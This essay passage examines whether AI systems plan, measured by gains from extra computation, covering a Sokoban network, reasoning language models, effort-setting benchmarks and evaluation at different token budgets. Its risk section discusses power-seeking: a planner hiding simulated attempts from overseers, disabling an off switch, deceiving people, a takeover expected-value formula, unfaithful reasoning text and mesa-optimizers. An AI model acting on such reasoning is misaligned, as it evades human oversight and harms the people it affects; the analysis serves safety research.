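Contrary to this objection, the strict sense does not require a system to assign values to routes. Breadth-first search explores every route at the same pace and returns the first one to reach the goal. It finds the shortest route without giving any route a value, and it clearly counts as search. The Sokoban network also chooses between routes by working out where they lead, although less reliably.

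A harder objection to answer is that the network draws routes on a map without simulating what happens to the whole puzzle. Pushing one box changes the level for the other three. A full search tracks each new arrangement, whereas the plan channels lay all the routes over a single grid. The network does account for some interactions, as in the level where it learned to wait with box C. But it can also fail in simple ways. In one level, it tried endlessly to push two boxes onto the same target, as we would expect from a system that plans each route without properly checking how the routes fit together.

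More time doesn't remove these limits. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger levels by replacing its final part, which works only on a 10-by-10 grid. In most collections of levels, two to four thinking steps helped and further steps didn't, though one level needed 128. The network solved another level with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more. It solved simple zigzag mazes up to 15 by 15 but no larger ones, however long it had. In the 2025 paper, the researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by strengthening the weights that extend paths, but that changes the network.

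An ordinary search program keeps improving with extra time more than a recurrent network does. Guez and colleagues trained a version of their network on medium levels, and it solved 80% of the hardest set in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a much smaller network solved 94%, but took 10 hours.

The answer to Garfinkel's question also depends on what counts as a simple network. The designers didn't program the search, but they gave the network a memory for every square and weights that connect neighbouring squares, which suits a puzzle about moving things around a grid. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a similar network that plays a small version of Pac-Man, also on a grid. They considered it an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

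## Language models that reason before they answer

The most widely used AI systems are now language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Garfinkel's argument about feedforward networks applies to each token such a model writes but not to the whole system, because the model can write more text before it answers. Users can usually control roughly how much it writes. Such a model plans in the strict sense if more reasoning improves its answers by simulating the outcomes of possible actions.

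### How writing adds steps

Each time a language model writes a token, a simple program adds it to the text and runs the network again, so the output of the last layer becomes part of the input to the first. If the network has *L* layers and writes *n* reasoning tokens before its answer, a calculation can pass through up to *L* × (*n* + 1) layers in sequence.

A model with 100 layers that writes 30 reasoning tokens takes 3,100 steps, about as many as the commenter in Garfinkel's thread attributed to half a minute of human thought. Current models write far more tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes about 27,000 per task at its highest setting.

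Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, don't lengthen the chain because they carry no result from the last layer back to the first. A reasoning token does carry a result, but it conveys less than 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The network can also use its internal states from earlier positions, but the states from late layers feed only into later layers, so a result that has reached the last layer can return to the first only as written text.

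The network and the program that feeds its text back to it form a recurrent system. This system can run for more steps with the same weights and no new observations, as the strict sense requires. AlphaGo's programmers wrote a search that tries moves and compares the results, but the program around a language model only adds tokens to the text. If the text contains a simulation, the network must have learned to write one.

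### How reward teaches a model to reason

Language models can do some reasoning after training only on human text, and early users got more of it by asking for step-by-step answers. Developers then used reinforcement learning to make models reason at length without being asked. Hanna and Corrado describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 this way. R1 wrote its reasoning between two markers and its answer after them. A program checked only the answer and gave R1 a reward if it was correct. R1 also received a reward for using the markers properly.

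For example, suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem and gets four right, having checked its work in three of the correct attempts and three of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training pushes checking up by 3 × 0.75 and down by 3 × 0.25, a net push of +1.5. The ten attempts without a check give a net push of −1.5. The model therefore checks more often next time, although nobody rewarded it for checking.

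DeepSeek reported that one version, trained without worked examples of reasoning, improved from about 16% to over 70% on a 2024 mathematics competition, and that its reasoning grew longer during training. This kind of training reinforces whatever text tends to come before correct answers. That text might be a search through possible moves, but it might also be a recalled formula or a second attempt at a sum.

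### Thinking as an action

Reasoning text earns no reward by itself and delays the answer, so it isn't obvious why a system trained only by reward would produce it. Hanna and Corrado studied this with a mathematical model that separates the state of the world, *s*, from a "thought state", τ. At each step, the system takes either an ordinary action, which can change *s* and earn a reward, or a thought action, which changes only τ and earns nothing. For a language model, τ is the reasoning written so far, and each reasoning token is a thought action. As in Dyna, every step discounts later rewards by γ, so each thought action lowers the present value of the rewards that follow it.

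They first proved that an optimal policy never takes thought actions. If a policy takes *k* thought actions, reaches the thought state τ*, and then acts, its value is γᵏ · *v*(*s*, τ*). A policy that took the same ordinary action immediately would have the higher value *v*(*s*, τ*). Similarly, Shannon's machine with a dictionary of perfect chess moves would gain nothing by thinking.

Thinking can pay only while the policy is imperfect, and only if the system acts better after the thought than before it. Policy iteration, the standard procedure that the model uses for learning, picks the option with the highest value under the current policy. It picks a thought action that leads to τ′ only if

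γ · *v*(*s*, τ′) > *q*(*s*, τ, *a*) for every ordinary action *a*,

where *q* is the value of taking *a* now and following the current policy afterwards.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the best ordinary action is worth 0.3, and after one thought the system would act in a way worth 0.8. Thinking is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so learning favours it. If a second thought would raise 0.8 to 0.85, it is worth 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is less than the 0.8 from acting immediately, so the system should stop after one. A second thought is worthwhile only if it raises the value above about 0.89. This gives a rule for when to stop thinking. Tree search normally lacks such a rule, and programmers usually let it run for as long as they can.

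Hanna and Corrado illustrated the result with a corridor of ten positions and a goal at the right-hand end. The system initially walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of learning, it switches to the better thought state, then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it no longer switches when it is close to the goal. After ten, it walks straight to the goal from any position without thinking. This agrees with Garfinkel's view that learning can eventually produce any policy that planning can.

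The starting policy must therefore already be capable of better behaviour after thinking, and it must think often enough for the system to learn this. Let *p*₀ be the chance of reaching the goal without the thought, *p*₁ the chance after it, and *p*_c the chance that the untrained system has the thought. Hanna and Corrado showed that thinking makes the problem easier to learn, by a standard measure of difficulty, if *p*_c · *p*₁ > *p*₀. If *p*₀ is 1% and *p*₁ is 20%, the system would need to have the thought more than one time in 20.

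To see whether language models start out in this condition, the researchers asked 11 of them to add five four-digit numbers, with and without the partial sums written out. Accuracy rose in every model, and in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, it went from 5% to 96%. The researchers supplied the correct partial sums, so each model had only one addition left to do. The result is good evidence that the text affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the models would have written those sums without help.

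They also trained a small transformer to walk to one corner of a 5-by-5 grid after the symbol A and to the opposite corner after B. They then rewarded it only for visiting both corners in order. It learned this task much faster when it could write the symbols itself. It wrote A, walked to the first corner, wrote B and walked to the second. Without the earlier training, it never learned the task, whether or not it could write symbols.

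None of these thoughts involves prediction. Writing A calls up a stored skill, and Hanna and Corrado note that thought actions involve no lookahead. Their model also assumes that rewards are never negative, because otherwise a system could think just to delay a penalty. It further assumes that the world doesn't change while the system thinks, which isn't true for a driver in traffic. Under these assumptions, the model explains why reward alone could give a system something that works like a search budget, but the gains from thinking need not come from simulation.

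### Effort settings

Most developers now let users choose how much a model reasons, usually with levels from "low" to "max". Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives one model's scores at five levels. Each score combines results from nine sets of tasks, including coding, physics, factual knowledge and office work.

| Effort | Score | Tokens written in the whole test | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
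| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

The score rises by 14 points from the lowest setting to the highest, and nine of those points come from the first step. The "high" setting achieves 12 of the 14 points with less than half the tokens of "max". The last step adds two points and uses 22 million more tokens, so each extra token raises the score less than a tenth as much as in the first step.

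Anthropic's Claude models show a similar pattern. On an earlier version of the same index, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 58 for Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort and 66 at max effort, which used 11 times as many tokens. The setting just below max scored 65. For the newer Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says that most of the gain comes by the "high" setting and that gains above it are uneven. Anthropic suggests the top setting mainly for open-ended problems, such as those in mathematics and scientific discovery.

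On longer tasks, the gains can continue at higher effort settings. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 had an Elo rating of 1,223 at low effort and 1,470 at medium on AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-step office work. Artificial Analysis gives 1,685 at max effort. By the Elo formula, medium would beat low about 81% of the time, and max would beat medium about 78% of the time.

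Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that, at their highest settings in November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60. Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens in the test, about five times as many as GPT-6 Astra. Scores at the top setting don't show how much a model gains from its reasoning budget, because better training also raises them. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task. Anthropic likewise found that Fable 5.2 at low effort came close to Fable 5.1 at higher settings. Training seems to replace some of the reasoning, much as it replaced search in Jones's Hex programs.

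These curves are performance profiles, and they meet the behavioural half of Garfinkel's criterion. But the index includes tasks, such as recalling facts, that involve no actions to look ahead to. Some of the gain on long tasks also comes from finishing more of them, which raises the score even if the model makes no better decisions along the way. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.2 sometimes ends its turn before the work is done, and does so more often at low and medium effort.

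### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to act to find out what the goal is and how things move. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which makes the test, reports two ways of running the model. In the standard version, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning from earlier turns.

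| Effort | Score with notes only | Score with reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When GPT-6 Astra kept its reasoning, it scored almost perfectly at every setting, so we can't tell from these games whether it benefits from a larger budget. MuZero's results in Pong were flat for the same reason. When GPT-6 Astra kept only its notes, its score rose steeply from low to max, but it was twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. With reasoning turned off, the model may have worked things out in its notes instead.

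A higher reasoning setting doesn't always use more computation overall. With its reasoning kept, the model cost $17,332 to run at the max setting and $23,457 with no reasoning, perhaps because better decisions meant fewer turns. The setting comes closer to controlling how much the model thinks on each turn.

The ARC-AGI-3 games also isolate planning less well than Sokoban does, because a player that thinks harder may choose more informative experiments and do better by learning more. A fair test of planning in the strict sense would stop the game at one position, after the model has worked out the rules, and vary the model's effort on that move alone.

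### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning can make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built problems on which the models of the time became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details. In one example, a person has an apple and an orange, there is a 61% chance that the apple is a Red Delicious, and the model has to say how many fruits the person has. The answer is two, but the percentage was more likely to distract Claude models when they reasoned at length. OpenAI's models resisted such distractions, but when a question resembled a famous problem, they tended to treat it as that problem.

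In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, but longer reasoning led some models to give more weight to less useful facts.

The researchers designed these problems to provoke the effect, so they don't show how common it is in ordinary use. Any decline in current models' broad scores is small. In another version of its index, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.1 at 43 with medium effort, 47 with high, 50 with xhigh and 49 with max. The one-point drop from xhigh to max may be noise. Even a real drop at the highest effort setting would not stop a model from meeting Garfinkel's criterion.

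Models tend to spend longer on harder problems, as chess players do, so comparing a model's long answers with its short ones is a misleading way to judge whether more reasoning helps. Researchers have to give the model the same problem at different settings for how much it reasons.

### Who decides when to stop

Somebody outside the program sets the number of simulations in AlphaGo, whereas a language model and its user both influence how much the model reasons. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 offers five effort levels and also adjusts the depth and length of its reasoning to each prompt. At high effort or above, Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply, even to a greeting. Anthropic found that at medium effort and above, telling the model to answer directly did not stop it from thinking.

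The user chooses a setting *e*, and the model then chooses its own budget *b*(*x*, *e*) for each input *x*. Researchers who vary *e* therefore measure both how much the model gains from reasoning and how well it directs reasoning to the inputs where it helps. A model that reasoned briefly about easy questions and at length about hard ones could do well on a small average budget. Anthropic also says that the setting changes how the model thinks and how many tools it uses, so runs at high and low effort differ in more than length.

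Some developers have also offered a fixed limit on reasoning tokens, which is closer to a search budget. A stricter test would let the model reason freely, stop it after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, and ask for an answer each time. These answers would correspond to the provisional choices of the sealed Go machine. If the later answers were better on average, the model would have been improving its decision as it reasoned.

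A system can meet the criterion without choosing when to stop. The Sokoban network gained thinking time by pacing, but it would still have met the criterion if extra steps could have come only from the researchers.

### Is the written reasoning a simulation?

A model playing a game, unlike one doing a sum, has actions whose outcomes it could simulate, and models often write what looks like lookahead. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted, and which actions to take in which order. One note listed a sequence of changes to extend or shorten two coloured mechanisms to the required lengths. The model had worked out these rules during the game and then used them to prepare several actions ahead. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

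DeepSeek's reports include cases in which its model interrupted a solution to re-examine an earlier step. This resembles backtracking in a search program.

Such text could still have little to do with how the model chose its answer. Suppose a model considers the earlier chess position, writes that a pawn will take the queen if the queen takes the bishop, and then chooses the knight move. A researcher could change the text to say that Black can't recapture, and let the model continue. If it now plays the queen move, its choice depended on the written prediction. If it still plays the knight move, the text didn't determine the choice, though the network might have looked ahead within a forward pass.

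Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a related test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1, so it often left out something that had affected the answer. This doesn't show that the text had no effect, because incomplete reasoning can still contribute to the answer.

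In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve mazes by writing out the steps of an A* search and then the route. The models sometimes found a correct route after writing an invalid search. Models trained on search steps from unrelated mazes did about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The extra text helped these models even though the steps it described were wrong for the maze. The models were small and trained only on mazes, so the finding may not apply to large models trained on many tasks.

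There is also a strong argument that the text matters in hard problems. If a problem takes 1,000 steps that each depend on the last, and the network has 100 layers, some intermediate results have to pass through the written tokens, as the partial sums did in the sums experiment. The network can't complete the calculation without using these tokens, though it might use them differently from how a reader would interpret them, as it may have done in the maze experiment.

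Current models are getting harder to examine from outside. ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that GPT-6 Astra kept between turns, and LeMagIT's *GPT-6.2 Astra et Sol* (2026) reports that the training of the newer GPT-6.2 models made their reasoning less transparent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that these models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens, and a shorter text leaves researchers less to edit and test.

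### Planning problems and the critics

*Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition of a planning problem used in automated planning. A problem has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the next state after each action, a starting state and a set of goal states. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal. Ordinary search programs are a good comparison for language models because they have solved such problems for decades.

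The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has long argued that language models retrieve plausible plans instead of working them out. One of his group's tests uses Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks. Another version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the same problems but replaces the names of the actions and conditions with misleading words. A program that searches using the stated rules does equally well on both versions, while one that relies on familiar examples should do worse on Mystery Blocksworld.

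In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported the results of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*

| Problems | Best model without trained reasoning | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | Under 5% | 52.8% |

o1-preview solved only about 24% of Blocksworld problems that needed 20 to 40 moves. An ordinary planning program solved every problem in both versions, each in a fraction of a second.

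These results are weaker evidence against planning than they seem. People would also do worse with misleading names, and few could work out 40 moves in their heads. A tree search with poor priors is still a search, though it needs more computation. Similarly, a model that has lost its familiar cues may still be planning but need more reasoning. To show that o1-preview didn't plan in the strict sense, the critics would have needed to vary its reasoning and find either no gain or a gain that didn't depend on its predictions.

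Later models did much better. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a leading planning program. Disguising the names still reduced its success, but by less than in earlier models. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra almost completed ARC-AGI-3, whose games it could not have known from training. These results largely refute the claim that language models can find plans only for familiar problems, at least when the rules are fixed and an action always has the same effect. They have little bearing on the critics' argument about the role of the written text, which concerns how a model reaches a plan rather than whether the plan works.

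### Agent programs

Many products put a language model inside an agent program, which calls the model repeatedly, runs its commands and gives it the results. The program can have its own search budget, such as the number of calls or parallel copies, even if the model answers each call without reasoning.

Sometimes another part of the program does the searching. Cao and colleagues describe LLM+P, in which a language model translates a problem into a formal planning language, an ordinary planner solves it, and the model translates the solution back. The whole system looks ahead, but the model only translates. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests a plan and separate programs check it. In one version, the model tries again if they find a mistake. If a checker works out what each step would lead to, the combined system looks ahead and can improve its plan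 with more rounds.

GPT-6 Astra wrote its own search programs when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols. Another of its programs compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Researchers can read the code, change its predictions, or limit how many positions it examines, so they don't have to guess whether the text is a simulation. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, but the model did more than the translator in LLM+P because it wrote the search itself.

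Thinking and learning are also hard to separate in agent programs. Cao and colleagues distinguish open-loop planning, where a system writes its whole plan at the start, from closed-loop planning, where it chooses each action after seeing the results so far. Most agents work in a closed loop, so a larger budget often gives them new observations as well as more thinking. A coding agent that changes a live website, sees it fail and repairs it has learned from real experience, whereas one that first tries the change on an exact copy has simulated the outcome, even though it ran the same code.

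## What the criterion shows about risk

Carlsmith listed planning among the properties that could make AI systems dangerous. He thought it mattered because a system that predicts the effects of its actions can discover that power would help it. Garfinkel thought planning might matter because it changes how a system arrives at new behaviour. Both worries are harder to rule out when users can give a system more time to think.

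### Garfinkel's reasons

In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel suggested that planning might be a rough sign of capability. A system that plans can cope with situations its experience doesn't cover, because it can simulate the experience it lacks. He gave this reason little weight, since Carlsmith's argument already listed advanced capabilities as a separate property. Planning is also an unreliable sign of capability. Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer plays at grandmaster level with almost no search, while a program that looks two moves ahead and judges positions only by counting pieces plans in the strict sense but plays weakly.

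Planning could also let a large change in behaviour go unnoticed. In Garfinkel's example, a system that learned to murder by trial and error would fail repeatedly, adjusting slightly each time, and people would see the failures. A system that worked out how to murder in a simulation nobody could read might give no sign before it acted.

Suppose a system needs 50 attempts to get something right, and overseers have a 10% chance of noticing each real attempt. If all 50 are real, the chance that the overseers notice none of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the system simulates the first 49 and carries out only the last, the chance that they notice nothing is 90%.

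The difference depends on overseers being unable to read the simulation. If they had the same 10% chance of noticing each simulated attempt, simulation would hide nothing. Anyone can print AlphaGo's search tree as a list of moves. Researchers took years to learn to read the Sokoban network's routes, even though the network is very small. Language models write much of their reasoning as text, but that text can leave out things that affected the answer. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task models can complete without writing out any reasoning. This estimates how much reasoning a model could hide, whether or not it does. Redwood considers the estimate a lower bound, partly because models trained to reason at length may be unused to answering briefly.

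Garfinkel's last reason, which he called somewhat speculative, concerns planning that emerges in training without anyone designing it. In reinforcement learning, developers write the reward, so they can change what the system learns to do. A network that develops its own way of planning also develops its own way of judging outcomes, which developers can't edit directly. Leela's chess network is a mild example, since researchers had to work out what was happening inside it before they could weaken its apparent preference for safe moves.

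The criterion does not imply that planners behave differently from learners. As Garfinkel noted, a chess program can learn to protect its queen without planning. If power is as useful in the world as a queen is in chess, a system could learn to seek it in the same way. But his murder example implies a limit to this comparison. A chess program can lose its queen in thousands of training games without alarming anyone, whereas a system that learned to seize power by trial and error would have to fail repeatedly in front of its developers.

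Garfinkel was unsure how much planning adds to the risk. He didn't know, for instance, whether a planning process would favour the intermediate steps towards dangerous behaviour even if nobody was watching. His answers implied a 0.4% chance of an existential catastrophe of the kind Carlsmith described by 2070, though he later wrote that he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% a year later. They disagreed mainly about whether it would be much harder to build systems that don't seek power than to build attractive ones that do. Garfinkel thought this was 15% likely and Carlsmith 40%, assuming that such systems were possible and people had strong reasons to build them.

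### Noticing that power would help

Carlsmith hypothesized that capable planners with an accurate picture of the world will, by default, have reasons to gain and keep power, because power helps with many objectives. If a system can predict that its overseer may switch it off, and that this would leave its task unfinished, it can also predict that disabling the off switch would help. A system could make this prediction and act on it even if its overall policy were completely fixed.

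In the comments, he described a case in which none of a developer's earlier planners had sought power. The developer then trains a new planner that can run more sophisticated simulations. In some situations, the new planner finds that seeking power would be advantageous and seeks it, or starts deceiving people. Its weights and mapping from inputs to outputs stay fixed throughout.

The earlier chess example shows how a good record can mislead in such a case. A program that counts pieces without considering Black's reply never plays the knight move, however many times it faces the position, but one that looks a turn further plays it at once. Someone who had watched only the shallower program would have no warning of this change. The change doesn't require new training, because letting the same program search further is enough to cause it.

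Carlsmith agreed that planning, in what he took to be Garfinkel's sense, adds its own danger, because a system that can improve its policy without new data is more likely to surprise people. He saw this as part of the general risk from systems that keep learning after release.

He also thought Garfinkel had drawn too sharp a contrast between learning and planning. A system can learn *how to plan* by trial and error in the real world, then plan something that its training never rewarded. The Sokoban network learned to plan from reward alone. Overseers could therefore watch every real attempt during training and see only harmless plans, yet the trained system might still be able to make harmful ones.

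Garfinkel's best objection was that a system can find a harmful plan without choosing it. It might simulate killing its user, correctly predict that this would keep it running, and rate the plan so low that it never chooses it. He imagined a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Almost all of the car's possible futures require turning the engine on, so nearly any goal defined over its movements would favour doing so. But if people consistently give negative feedback when the engine starts, the car easily learns to leave it off. Adding finer speed settings makes the engine far more useful without making this lesson any harder to learn. Garfinkel acknowledged that a car that doesn't plan might be too simple a case.

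Carlsmith replied that training systems to dislike seeking power might well work, and called this one of his main sources of optimism. He also described a common worry that a system will find the nearest alternative to whatever its training ruled out. For example, a system that has learned not to kill people might freeze them instead. A system that searches longer would consider more such alternatives, so an aversion that holds during a short search might fail during a longer one.

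Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists other conditions a system must meet before it would rationally try to take over the world. Its search has to include takeover plans. A person fetching coffee for a colleague, for example, doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it. The system also has to care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for a takeover to be useful. If it only cares about delivering coffee in the next five minutes, a takeover that takes longer won't help. Finally, it has to judge the takeover plan better than its best harmless plan.

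A simplified version of this last comparison is

*p* · *S* + (1 − *p*) · *F* − *I* > *B*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *S* and *F* are the values the system places on success and failure, *I* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and *B* is the value of its best harmless plan. Suppose *S* is 100, *F* is 0, *I* is 10 and *B* is 80. The system attempts a takeover only if *p* is above 90%. If the best takeover plan it can find in a short search has a 50% chance of success, it carries on with its work. If a longer search finds one with a 95% chance, it switches, although its goals are the same as before. A longer search might also find a better harmless plan, which would raise *B*, so more thinking doesn't always push a system towards taking over.

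### One setting that raises capability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, worries that people could make a dangerous system more capable by turning up a setting. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an edited chat from September 2021, he imagined the world ending with an artificial general intelligence that people can crank up "by adding more computing resources to it". He expected that for a long period such a system would be safe only if nobody turned it up too far. If DeepMind built it first, a government might steal the code and run it "with higher bounds on the for loops", which would let parts of the program repeat more times. Yudkowsky thought that even if the first three groups with the code showed restraint, the fourth would not.

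Carlsmith agreed that a system with such a setting is considerably more worrying than one without it, but he thought the question was largely separate from his disagreement with Garfinkel about planning. Examples support him, since a system can have the setting without looking ahead, as majority voting does, or look ahead without giving its owner a setting to turn up, as the sealed Go machine does.

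The strict sense is still more closely connected to Yudkowsky's worry than the loose sense. Any system that meets Garfinkel's criterion improves with more computation, over some range, so a thief who can change its code can probably make it more capable. Leela's network may plan in the loose sense during a single pass, but to improve it the thief would have to build a search around it or train it further.

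How much a thief could gain from extra computation varies widely. Search made AlphaGo Zero far stronger but added almost nothing to MuZero in most Atari games. For language models, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports diminishing returns and a plateau in every period it examined. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI. Matching a model trained with ten times as much computation took roughly 25 times as much computation per answer. The better-trained models also scored higher at every level of computation per answer.

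More computation also costs money. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if capability comes increasingly from the computation used to run a model, keeping its weights secret becomes less important. A stolen copy would be of limited use to someone who couldn't afford to run it for long. This is less reassuring about the governments in Yudkowsky's scenario, which could afford a lot of computation.

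Rules based on how much computation a developer used in training have a related problem, because a model below the limit may become more capable when it is run with more computation. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that such thresholds may become less useful for deciding which models need extra scrutiny. MIRI's data suggest that they still have some value, since the highest scores require a lot of computation both in training and in use.

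### Optimizers inside trained networks

Two years before Garfinkel and Carlsmith's exchange, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined a related concept, the optimizer. An optimizer is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well by an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well because someone searched for a design that would, but the cap isn't an optimizer because it does no searching itself.

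Training also searches through possible weights, and it might produce a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. They mainly worry that its objective could differ from the one used in training. Suppose a network learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to look for doors or for anything red, and developers couldn't tell which until it reached a maze with blue doors and red furniture. They also worry that a network might contain a powerful search its programmers never intended, which is close to Garfinkel's concern about emergent planning.

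Their definition overlaps with the strict and loose senses of planning but differs from both.

| System | Optimizer? | Plans in the strict sense? | Plans in the loose sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program that tries numbers until one divides 1,591 | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program that counts pieces after each possible move and stops | Yes | No | Yes |
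| Leela's network without search | Unknown | No | In some positions |
| Sokoban network | Disputed | Probably | Yes |
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |

The factoring program doesn't predict the results of actions, so it couldn't work out that power would help it, however long it ran. Carlsmith's argument applies only to systems that predict consequences, and the loose sense includes this requirement.

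The strict sense of planning adds the search budget. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour, so researchers have to look inside to establish it. By varying the search budget, researchers can get some evidence without looking inside, and can also learn how much more capable the system could become without further training.

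But neither sense of planning specifies a system's objective, which is what Hubinger and colleagues most wanted to know. They assumed that a system that searches will pursue a coherent objective, and acknowledged in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

The Sokoban network shows how hard their definition of a mesa-optimizer is to apply. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues present the network as a concrete example of one. They found plans, a model of the game and "sort of a value function" in it. The value function is the weakest part of the case, because the definition requires an explicit objective. Routes in the network suppress each other, and whether this counts as scoring them against an objective depends on how explicit the objective has to be.

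### Testing at more than one budget

Garfinkel wrote in his review that the most relevant evidence about emergent planning would be models that do dramatically better with more "time to think". If a system has this property, a test result holds only for the token budget used in the test. A model that fails a dangerous task with a million tokens may succeed with fifty million, without any change to its weights.

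In 2025, evaluators commonly dealt with this by giving models enough tokens for their scores to level off. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, points out that this doesn't work if the score never levels off. Evaluators can instead set a target score and report the cost of reaching it, but this gives no finite figure for a model that can't reach the target.

From November 2025, models' results in cybersecurity tests levelled off less often as their token budgets grew. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests that AISI ran alongside the company Irregular. Before November 2025, a larger budget had rarely changed results, because models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's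 tasks only when the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. That is about five percentage points for each of between four and five doublings. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so cost would do little to stop someone from misusing a model for tasks like these.

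Evaluators also have reasons to keep a fixed token limit. In 2026, AISI was still estimating the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 2.5 million tokens. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that the limit kept results comparable between models. Without it, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate the length of task they could handle. The newest models completed nearly all of the longest tasks, which would take a person up to 12 hours, even with the limit.

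In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the tests beyond cybersecurity. They ran six models on five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. Models could submit answers repeatedly. In one condition the system told them whether each answer was correct, and in the other it told them only that it had saved the answer. Scores in mathematics, expert knowledge and one set of software tasks kept rising at budgets well above those that evaluators normally use. In medicine, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

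Testing models with a fixed token budget can also distort estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

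Not all of that gain comes from better decisions. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that larger tasks take more work. A person needs ten times as long to copy ten pages as to copy one, without thinking harder about any of them. AISI likewise found that tasks that take a skilled person longer require more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. To separate the two effects, Redwood suggests comparing a model's cost with a person's for the same task.

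Like other tests of agents, these mix planning with learning, because models that run code or get feedback gain new information. In the condition closest to Garfinkel's criterion, models answered the expert-knowledge questions without tools or feedback, so they had only the question and their own reasoning to work with.

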